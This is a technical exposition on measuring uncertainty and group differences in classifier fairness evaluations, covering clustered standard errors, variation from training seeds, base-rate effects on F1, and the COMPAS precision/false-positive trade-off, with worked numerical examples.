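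Data like these are clustered by person, so they need a clustered standard error. Miller explains the method for average scores on tests in which several questions belong together. The ordinary calculation adds up the squares of each question's deviation from the average. The clustered one also adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The clustered calculation tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

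The same method works for F1 once one knows how much each label raises or lowers the score. In the non-binary matrix, 2TP+FP+FN is 56. Each true positive raises F1 by 2(1−F1)/56 = 0.010, each error lowers it by F1/56 = 0.013, and true negatives have no effect. To get the clustered standard error, one adds up these effects within each person, squares each person's total, sums the squares and takes the square root. If all 64 labels came from different people, this would give the same 0.068 as before. If five of the errors came from one person, their effects would be added before squaring, so those five labels would contribute five times as much to the squared standard error as they would if they came from five people.

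#### The design effect

The calculation above needs the individual predictions. Readers who only have a published table can still get a rough idea from the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the squared standard error. Suppose that every person gave c labels, and that the correlation between any two labels from one person is ρ. (This is the correlation between their pulls on the score. It can be low even if the person's labels are all the same.) Each label then adds its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the c−1 other labels from the same person. So

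design effect = 1 + (c−1)ρ

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so clustering makes no difference, and it rises to c when ρ is 1, so each person counts as a single observation.

An invented confusion matrix that fits the doctoral row's published F1 of 0.525 has TP 58, FP 53, FN 52 and TN 87. About 44% of its labels are positive, close to the 45% in the whole toxicity test set. If the labels were independent, the 95% interval for F1 would be 0.445 to 0.605. The whole interval is below the model's overall F1 of 0.645, so a reader might conclude that the model really does predict people with doctorates less well.

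With c = 6 and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 250 labels are worth as much as 100 independent ones, and the interval widens by √2.5 = 1.58, to ±0.13. It now runs from 0.40 to 0.65 and just includes the overall score. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real correlation. The interval reaches 0.645 once ρ is 0.25 or more:

| ρ | Design effect | Doctoral F1, 95% interval |
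|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.525 ± 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.525 ± 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.525 ± 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.525 ± 0.15 |

Whether the doctoral score is surprisingly low therefore depends on a number that isn't in the paper. (Checking whether an interval contains the overall score is also only a rough substitute for testing the difference between groups.)

With the same ρ, the non-binary row, which has 4.6 labels per person, would have a design effect of about 2.1 and an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

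Uneven clusters increase the sampling error further, because people with many labels have more influence. The formula still holds if c is the cluster size averaged over labels instead of people, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of labels. Suppose the 250 doctoral labels come from 20 people with two labels each and 21 people with ten each. People still have about six labels on average, but c is 8.7. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is then 3.3 instead of 2.5, and the interval is ±0.15.

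Labels can also be clustered by text. The 6,018 hate speech labels from women are spread over at most 2,670 texts, so many texts have labels from several women. If a text is hard to predict for one of them, it is probably hard for the others. The interval of ±0.014 for women is therefore also too narrow, though even at twice that width it would be far narrower than the non-binary group's. Clustering by text should matter less in the smallest groups, because their members rarely label the same text.

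### Resampling people

The bootstrap has a simple fix for clustering: resample people instead of labels. For the doctoral row, one would

1. list the roughly 40 annotators with doctorates
2. draw 40 of them at random, putting each one back before drawing the next
3. take all the labels of everyone drawn, twice for those drawn twice
4. compute precision, recall and F1 on these labels
5. repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of each score.

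If one person's labels are unusually hard to predict, resampling by annotator adds or removes them together, as recruiting different people would. This method doesn't require estimating ρ or assuming clusters of equal size, but only someone with the annotator identifiers can use it, because it requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used this approach on a language model that they trained to imitate survey respondents. Their data come from a South Korean survey in which each person rated the accuracy of up to 36 claims about COVID-19. They tested whether traits such as age or trust in intuition had the same relationship to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones in the simulated answers as in the real ones. They drew 1,000 samples of whole respondents with replacement and repeated the entire analysis on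 each sample. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the simulation scored 0.85 for all 1,392 respondents (interval 0.76 to 0.89) and 0.40 for the 215 conservatives (interval 0.00 to 0.65). Treating each rating as independent would have made the 215 conservatives look like several thousand people. The paper calls the subgroup gaps "suggestive".

Resampling people doesn't help much when there are very few of them. With 14 non-binary annotators, the sample size is effectively 14, so the bootstrap has the same trouble as it would with 14 independent labels. Clustered standard errors also have this problem. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with clustered questions, normal intervals using these standard errors were too narrow in small samples. The only method with the right coverage throughout was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution.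 Their model is for accuracy, and a version for F1 would need separate TP, FP, FN and TN rates for each person.

Software is making the more routine corrections easier. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, argues that the statistics for clustered tests already existed but lacked a standard implementation. It takes a table of individual test items as input because overall scores lack the information these methods need.

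Even a well-computed interval only covers the variation that comes from which people and texts ended up in the test set. It doesn't measure how the model would perform for non-binary people who would never sign up for Mechanical Turk. It also treats the trained model as fixed. Choi and colleagues list this among their limitations. They trained each model only once, so their intervals leave out variation from the random seed and the choice of training respondents.

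## Variation from retraining and from the train–test split

Training the same classifier twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different models. Neural networks start from random weights and go through the training examples in a random order. Many also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These random choices depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech score of 0.725 ± 0.018, for example, is the mean and standard deviation of six training runs.

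This "±" measures how much the score changes when someone retrains the model. All six runs used the same training texts and the same 10,359 test labels, so it does not measure how the score would change with other annotators or other texts. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and give the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would show no variation, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5.

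For the whole hate speech test set, the sampling standard error of F1 is about 0.005 if the labels are independent, which is smaller than the variation of 0.018 across runs. For the 64 non-binary labels, the sampling standard error is 0.068. Reporting the non-binary score with the overall ± 0.018 would make it look almost four times as precise as it is.

### What each procedure captures

| Procedure | Training randomness | Choice of training cases | Choice of test cases | Recruitment of people |
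|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds on the same split | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resample the test set and keep the model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Resample the training set, retrain and keep the test set | If the seed changes | Yes | No | No |
| Make a new random split and retrain | If the seed changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resample the seeds and the test set together | Yes | No | Yes | No |
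| Collect new data and retrain | If the seed changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A new split can change a small group's size as well as its members. The hate speech test set has 31% of all labels, so non-binary annotators probably gave about 206 labels in total. Under other random splits, about 51 to 77 of them would usually be in the test set. The group's score would change too, so a model near a fixed fairness threshold could pass on one split and fail on another.

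The spread of scores across splits is not a standard error, because the splits all draw on the same people and their test sets overlap. Two random test sets that each hold 30% of the data share about 30% of their cases. Averaging over 100 splits can make a group's score look very precise even when the group has only 14 members.

The meaning of a "±" over several seeds depends on what the seed controlled. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), one seed sets both the initial weights and the train–test split, so the "±" over five seeds includes both training and sampling variation. Zhang and Çöltekin's "±" covers only training variation.

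### The order of the training data

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, measured how much the gaps between women and men change from one training run to the next. They used three datasets. Two come from a 2018 census survey of California, one for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 (195,665 people) and the other for predicting whether a person has a job (378,817 people). The third has 202,599 photographs of celebrities and is for predicting whether the person is smiling. They trained a small neural network 50 times in each setting, always with the same split.

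Their main measure was average odds, the mean of two gaps between women and men: the gap in recall and the gap in the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the model flags). It varied widely between runs, while overall F1 varied much less. The paper shows the size of this spread only in charts, but it gives numbers for the cause. Ganesh and colleagues kept the data order fixed while changing the initial weights, and then did the reverse. In each case they followed the gap through training and calculated how strongly it correlated between runs:

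| Task | Same data order, new initial weights | Same initial weights, new data order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The gap followed almost the same pattern of rises and falls in runs that used the same data order, even though the networks had started from different weights. Almost none of this similarity remained when the order changed. The last examples seen in training matter most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and trained them a little further on the same sequence of examples. Within one epoch (one pass through the data), the models' gaps moved to nearly the same value.

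To avoid the computation of retraining, they also propose measuring the gap after each of the later epochs of a single run. On the income data, the gaps from 200 epochs of one run had about the same distribution as those from 200 separate runs. But this network trained for 300 epochs, and its accuracy had settled by epoch 100. Zhang and Çöltekin's models trained for only seven epochs, so the method may not work for them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a similar method for large language models, which are often too expensive to train repeatedly. It uses the variation among the last few saved versions of the model from one run.

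It isn't clear that data order is always the largest source of variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) lists earlier studies of overall predictions that disagree. Two found that initial weights matter more than data order, and one found the opposite. Another found that changing a single bit of the initial weights was enough to produce all the usual variation.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech six times, with the same starting weights but a different seed each time. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the share of wrong words varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. The 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide, though it may be too narrow, because the dataset doesn't identify speakers and the bootstrap had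 to resample recordings instead. With dropout turned off, their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups still had 78% of its original standard deviation across seeds. The order of the training data is probably the main cause of the remaining variation, but they did not rule out small differences in how the processors add numbers.

The seed mattered less when the training data was larger and more varied. With 460 hours of speech, the seed affected group differences more than the degree of audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only 6.

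When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test set of recordings in different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best group became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds hardly changed (1.27 before, 1.22 after).

### Predictions that flip for individuals

A classifier's score can stay nearly the same after retraining even when many predictions change, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks, nearly all of them classification, with five seeds each. On one task, answering yes/no questions about a passage, average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet the predictions from any two runs differed on about 5% of the questions. Across the classification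 tasks, agreement between two runs ranged from 68% to 98%. These benchmarks have no demographic groups, so the results don't show which groups' predictions change.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023) studied this for predictions about people. They varied the training data instead of the seed, training 101 models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the training set. For each person in the test set, they computed self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree. It is 1 if all 101 models agree, about 0.7 if they split 83 to 18, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

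One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which means the model's prediction for them is essentially a coin toss that depends on which records happened to be in the training set.

Cooper and colleagues then let the 101 models vote and made no prediction for people with a self-consistency below 0.75. In a second version, each voter was itself a group of models. They report that nearly all their benchmarks came out close to fair, without any method designed to make them fairer, and that "most measurements of unfairness vanish". Here are three of their results, in percentage points:

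| Data and gap | Average single model | Vote | Vote among groups of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: false positive rate, non-white and white | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| New York mortgages: false negative rate, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Census income: false negative rate, women and men | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

On COMPAS and the mortgage data, voting did little to shrink the gap, which was already small for the average single model. The results support a narrower claim, that a large gap measured on one model or a handful may be mostly luck. The standard deviation of the COMPAS gap across single models was 1.8 points, nearly as large as the gap. The census income data are one of two exceptions where a clear gap remained.

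The gaps after voting also exclude everyone for whom the system made no prediction, which would be almost half of the COMPAS test set with one type of model. None of these models received race or sex as an input, so the findings may not apply to models that do.

### Why small groups can vary more between runs

A model has less to learn from when a group has few training examples, so its predictions for that group are less stable. In Ganesh and colleagues' income data, women earning over $50,000 were the smallest of the four combinations of gender and income. After epoch 100, when overall accuracy was already stable, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other combination. Changing the mix of examples at the end of training could also shift a group's accuracy within one epoch. A random training order may, by chance, put unusually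 many or few examples from a small group at the end.

Variation depends on more than group size. In Cooper and colleagues' census income data, predictions for men were less consistent than those for women, although men are the larger group. The training method also affects variation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 seeds to rerun a method that adjusts a model's predictions after training, and the group scores barely changed. Among the age groups, only the smallest group's scores varied measurably, and its false positive rate stayed within a range of 0.005.

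A small test group adds variation of its own, because flipped predictions have less chance to cancel out. Jordan gives a formula for the case where errors on different test cases are independent across runs:

variance of accuracy across runs = (1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1−eᵢ)

Here n is the number of test cases and eᵢ is the share of runs that get case i wrong. Suppose that, in each group, a quarter of the labels are each predicted correctly in half of the runs, and the rest get the same prediction in every run. The standard deviation across runs is then 3.1 percentage points for 64 labels from non-binary people and 0.3 for 6,018 labels from women, even if no run is really better than another for either group. In 60,000 runs of an image classifier, Jordan found a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 from the formula. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images did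 only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

Jordan found exceptions, including one large language model whose training was unstable, and Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech models appear to be another exception. Even if all 10,359 test labels were independent coin flips, the standard deviation of F1 would be only about 0.006, but it is 0.018. The runs must therefore differ in a way that affects many labels at once. The most likely difference is how often they predict "hateful", since the standard deviation of recall is 0.068.

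### One interval for both sources

Resampling the trained models and the test people together gives an interval that covers both kinds of variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) call this the Multi-Bootstrap in *The MultiBERTs*. For the non-binary annotators, one would resample people as in the previous section and, each time, also draw six models with replacement from the six trained ones and average their F1 scores on the resampled labels.

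Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of retraining BERT to weaken its association between gender and occupations, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Someone who looked only at variation across seeds would have been confident in an improvement that may not exist.

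Three or six models are few to resample from. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three seeds, uses a formula instead:

SE² = V + s²/3

V is the bootstrap variance from resampling people, s is the standard deviation across seeds, and 3 is the number of seeds. Because an estimate of s from three runs is imprecise, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96.

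With six runs, the last term is s²/6. Suppose that s is 0.018 for women, as in the whole test set, and 0.05 for non-binary annotators. Adding this term would raise the standard error from 0.007 to 0.010 for women, but proportionally much less for non-binary annotators, from 0.068 to 0.071. With 600 training runs, the standard error for non-binary annotators would still be 0.068.

None of this accounts for variation from the choice of training cases. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes a two-stage bootstrap that does. It resamples the whole dataset, then repeatedly draws training sets from each resample and tests each trained model on the cases left out. With 100 resamples and 10 training sets from each, this takes 1,100 training runs, which is feasible for logistic regression but rarely for a language model.

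### Using one model or comparing training methods

Someone who uses one fixed model needs that model's own score for each group, with an interval for sampling error. An average over training runs can be misleading, because any one of the six models behind the 0.711 for non-binary annotators could be noticeably better or worse for this group than the average suggests. The scores need to be measured again whenever the developer retrains the model.

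Tests should also use the numerical settings the model will run with. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fixed models with different kinds of arithmetic. Switching a small language model to a faster, less precise format changed only about 40 of its 204,204 decisions. But a larger model predicted that 54% of people had jobs, instead of 45%, when it ran in a compressed 8-bit format with different software. The gap between men and women in this share fell from 0.057 to 0.042, below the audit's limit of 0.05. This doesn't show that compression made the model fairer. The compressed model failed the same test when Zhang and Chu adjusted it to predict jobs for as many people as the original did, and the sampling interval for the gap included the limit.

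To claim that one training method is better for a group, a researcher needs several runs of each method and must account for variation from both retraining and the train–test split. Testing both methods on the same people helps a lot, because hard cases then lower both scores. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

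*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that four seeds can't give a significant result in a two-sided sign test, even if the same method wins every time, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. With six seeds the smallest p-value is 0.03, but the test still covers only variation from retraining, since every run is evaluated on the same people.

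## Differences between groups that are not noise: base rates and difficulty

With enough test cases and training runs, nearly all the noise in a group's score disappears, but gaps between groups often remain, even if the model is as good as possible. One cause is that groups have different base rates (shares of positive cases). Another is that some groups' cases are harder to predict.

### How precision and F1 depend on the base rate

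Take two groups of 1,000 people. In both, the model finds 80% of the positives (recall 0.8) and wrongly flags 20% of the negatives (false positive rate 0.2). The groups differ only in how many positives they have:

| Base rate | TP | FN | FP | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The model is no worse at recognizing positives or negatives in the second group. Its precision is lower there because the group has 900 negatives that it could misclassify as positive and only 100 positives to find.

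To see this in general, write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. As shares of the whole group, true positives are rπ, false negatives are (1−r)π and false positives are f(1−π). Putting these into the definitions gives

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1−π))

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1−π)/π)

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the same F1 formula in a different form. The base rate affects F1 only through (1−π)/π, the number of negatives per positive, which is 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. If the model produces no false positives, f is 0 and the base rate has no effect.

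In an extreme example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), recall is fixed at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.1, and F1 falls from 0.842 at a base rate of 0.5 to 0.016 at a base rate of 0.001. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 over the same range. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers prefer to F1 because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, falls from 0.704 to 0.074.

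The base rate can even change which of two models has the higher F1. Suppose model A has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, while model B has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. At a base rate of 0.5, A's F1 is 0.82 and B's is 0.73. At a base rate of 0.1, A's falls to 0.39 and B's to 0.59. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that this lets people cherry-pick a test set whose share of positives favors their own model.

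One simple way to take the base rate out of a comparison is to report recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) for each group. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of recall and the true negative rate, though for choosing language models that grade other models' answers. Another way is to recompute F1 as if every group had the same base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, F1 becomes 2r/(1+r+f), which *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) calls the skew-insensitive version of F1. It is 0.80 for both groups in the table. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) proposes a similar correction for precision.

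### Precision and error rates cannot all be equal

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the score's precision was about the same for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how both findings could be true.

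The ratio of false positives to true positives is (1−precision)/precision. It is also f(1−π)/(rπ). Setting the two equal and solving for f gives

f = π/(1−π) × (1−precision)/precision × r

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. In the COMPAS data from a county in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because recall was also higher for Black defendants.

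The usual statement of this result, for example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020), makes an exception for perfect prediction. By the formula, the exception also applies to a model that misses some positives, as long as it has no false positives, because precision is then 1 and f is 0 in every group.

Developers can choose which of the three measures will differ, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

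Groups with equal F1 scores can still have different false positive rates. If precision and recall are both 0.8 in two groups, F1 is also 0.8 in both. But if the base rates are 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the model wrongly flags 20% of the negatives in the first and about 2% in the second.

### The score of a rule that always says yes

A model that flags everyone has a recall and a false positive rate of 1. The formula for F1 then reduces to

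F1 = 2π/(1+π)

The F1 from flagging every case is a useful benchmark because it is the highest expected F1 a classifier can get with no information about individual cases, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing every model with the best uninformed guess, and calls it a major warning sign if the model does worse.

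In the toxicity test set, 45% of the annotators' labels are "toxic", partly because Zhang and Çöltekin counted any rating above "not at all toxic". Always predicting "toxic" would therefore give an F1 of 0.62. Their best model scores 0.645, and the other four score 0.628 (Socio Embedding), 0.616 (Socio Multi-Hot), 0.543 (Multi-Task) and 0.486 (Simple Model). The models do better against this baseline on hate speech, where it is 0.60 and the best model scores 0.725.

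The best toxicity model is still more useful than its F1 suggests, because its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.32, compared with 1 for the trivial rule. Zhang and Çöltekin also put the model at a disadvantage by using a threshold of 0.5. Lipton and colleagues showed that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach, which would be about a third here. The benchmark does show that an F1 of 0.645 is weak evidence of how well a model tells toxic comments from harmless ones.

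#### The transgender score

The model's F1 for transgender annotators is 0.904. A rule that labels every comment toxic has an F1 of 2π/(1+π), where π is the base rate, the share of comments the annotators called toxic. This rule would also score 0.904 if π were 0.82, or about 208 of these annotators' 252 comments. We therefore need their base rate to judge the model's score.

The scores of Simple Model, which only sees the text, allow a rough estimate. Its precision on toxicity is 0.453, almost exactly the base rate, so its flags are no better than random. It flags about 52% of the labels. A random guesser that flags a share q has a precision of π and a recall of q, so its F1 is 2πq/(π+q). One can solve this for π in each group:

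| Annotators | Simple Model F1 | Implied base rate | F1 of always "toxic" | Socio Contrastive F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.635 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| Not transgender | 0.482 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.637 |
| Religion very important | 0.525 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.702 |
| Religion not important | 0.428 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.554 |
| Master's degree | 0.538 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.738 |
| Doctoral degree | 0.466 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.525 |

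The last two columns are close in every row but the last. For example, labelling everything toxic would produce about the same large gap between religious and non-religious annotators. A model that has information about the annotator could reach 0.90 for transgender annotators by learning to label nearly all of their items toxic.

The estimates assume that Simple Model flags the same share of texts for every group and is equally uninformative for all of them. This assumption is fairly safe for the two religion groups, which have thousands of labels each. Their implied base rates also fit the results of Kumar and colleagues, who used a stricter cutoff and controlled for other traits. They found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who consider religion very important as for those who consider it unimportant. The base rates in the table imply a ratio of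 about 2.

The assumption is much weaker for 252 labels. If Simple Model happened to flag 60% of the transgender annotators' comments, their implied base rate would be 0.67 and the benchmark would be 0.80, so 0.904 would be a substantial improvement over the benchmark.

Base rates seem to account for somewhat more than half of the 0.21 gap between doctorate holders and people with master's degrees. The rest could still be noise, because so few people gave the 250 labels.

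### Four ways in which groups can differ

Base rates don't explain every difference between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports base rates from 0.08 to 0.61 across subgroups that the researchers found by searching for disparities. Recall also ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, though it wouldn't depend on the base rate if the model recognized positives equally well in every group. The researchers conclude that base rates alone can't justify the disparities.

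It doesn't follow that the model is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked which gaps would remain with unlimited, representative data and the best possible model. They distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ:

| Type | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
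|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The risk for given features | One group has more patients with several illnesses, but patients with the same records have the same risk |
| Outcome shift | The risk for given features | The mix of features | Patients with the same records return to hospital more often in one group, because fewer have help at home |
| Label shift | The base rate | What positives and negatives look like | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
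| Presentation shift | What positives and negatives look like | The base rate | A disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms |

The terms covariate shift and outcome shift apply when the features influence the outcome, and label shift and presentation shift apply when the outcome produces the features. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

The toxicity data are probably closest to outcome shift. Kumar and colleagues assigned comments at random, so large groups saw similar comments, but the groups judged them differently.

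#### Why the best possible model still has gaps

Even the best possible model, which predicts the true risk for every combination of inputs, makes mistakes, because a patient with a 60% risk of returning to hospital often doesn't return. Suppose half of group A's patients have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, while in group B the risks are 60% and 40%. Both groups have a base rate of 0.5. If this model flags everyone with a risk above 50%, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B.

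This is covariate shift. Group B's cases are harder, and more training would not close the gap. Better inputs might close it if they separated the patients who will return from those who won't.

Pfohl and colleagues found no setting in which the best possible model generally performs equally across groups on every measure. The closest case is label shift, where positives look the same in both groups and so do negatives. A group-blind model then has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, but its precision and F1 still differ because the base rates differ.

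#### What changes when the model knows the group

Giving the model the group attribute removes even that equality. In one of their simulations, two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 10%. There is one feature, which averages 1 for positives and −1 for negatives in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible models would score as follows, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Model | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
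|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 50% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Group-blind | 10% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Group-aware | 50% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Group-aware | 10% | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The group-aware model accounts for the rarity of positives in the second group, so it needs stronger evidence before it flags someone there. It makes fewer mistakes in both groups, but its recall in the second group falls from 0.72 to 0.46, and F1 falls slightly. The model's risk estimates for this group are now more accurate, yet someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that using the attribute had hurt the group.

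In the simulations, knowing the group improved predictions under every type of shift except covariate shift, where the other features already contain all the relevant information. It also made no difference when the features revealed a person's group. Recall and the true negative rate often moved in opposite directions, as they do here.

The attribute also affects which comparisons between groups are informative. If one compares only people who are alike in some respect, a gap should disappear when that respect fully explains it. The right thing to hold constant depends on the type of shift and on the model:

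| Type of shift | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The features | The features, if the model is the best possible |
| Label | The true label | The risk score, if the model is the best possible |
| Outcome, presentation or a mixture | None of these | The risk score, if the model is the best possible |

The risk score works for the best group-aware model because a score of 70% means a 70% risk in every group. This implies that in the toxicity example, having everyone label the same comments would not by itself make the models' scores equal across groups, since people would still judge them differently.

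### Weighted evaluation

Weighted evaluation is a way of holding something constant without having to find matching people. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole test population so that it resembles the group in the chosen respect, and then compare the model's score on the two. The steps are:

1. Choose what to hold constant, such as the features or the true label.
2. Estimate how likely each person in the test set is to belong to the group, given only that information.
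3. Use these probabilities as weights and compute the model's score on the whole test set.
4. Subtract this from the group's actual score. If the difference is zero, whatever one held constant can account for the gap.

Here is an invented test set with 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Accuracy in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 720 | 20 | 95% |
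| Complicated cases | 180 | 80 | 70% |

Accuracy is 90% for group A and 75% for group B. To check whether complicated cases explain the gap, we can weight each simple case in the test set by 20/740 = 0.027 and each complicated case by 80/260 = 0.308, which gives the test set the same mix as group B. Accuracy on the weighted test set is 75%, the same as for group B, so the mix of cases explains the whole gap. If accuracy for group B had been 65%, 10 points of the gap would have remained unexplained.

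The same weights work for F1, with the total weights of the true positives, false positives and false negatives replacing their counts.

Reweighting group B to resemble everyone would make each of its 20 simple cases stand for 37 people, so a single wrong prediction could change the result a lot. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the population instead, where no weight can exceed 1.

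Weighting does not reduce sampling error in the group's own score, so an F1 from 64 labels has the same wide interval before and after weighting. With so few members, it is also hard to estimate who is likely to belong to the group.

### The census experiments

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census survey data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. One was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned over $50,000, and the other was to predict which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. Base rates differed widely, and for income they ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. Always predicting a high income would therefore give an F1 of 0.33 for Hispanic people and 0.67 for white people.

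On the insurance task, knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other features generally didn't explain the performance gaps. On the income task, knowing the group helped less and the other features explained more of the gaps. The gaps on the income task therefore look more like covariate shift, though nobody knows the true causal structure of these data.

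The smallest group, "Other", combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. On the income task, the same risk score from the group-blind model corresponded to a different outcome rate for this group than for everyone else. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the model with race and ethnicity as an input may have fitted this group poorly because the group was relatively small, with 8,910 members.

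### Labels that are biased or subjective

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record only the reoffenders whom the authorities caught. She cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and 80% in group B. Measured against arrest records, a model that predicted reoffending perfectly would have a precision of 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B, because every reoffender the police missed would count as a false positive. Its F1 would be 0.67 for group A and 0.89 for group B. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would score 1.00 on both measures for both groups, but its predictions would reproduce the difference in policing.

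When a model predicts whether a particular annotator will find a comment toxic, the annotator's answer is the correct label by definition, so a difference in base rates between groups of annotators is a real difference of opinion. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.33 times as high for parents as for non-parents. They found no significant difference by gender.

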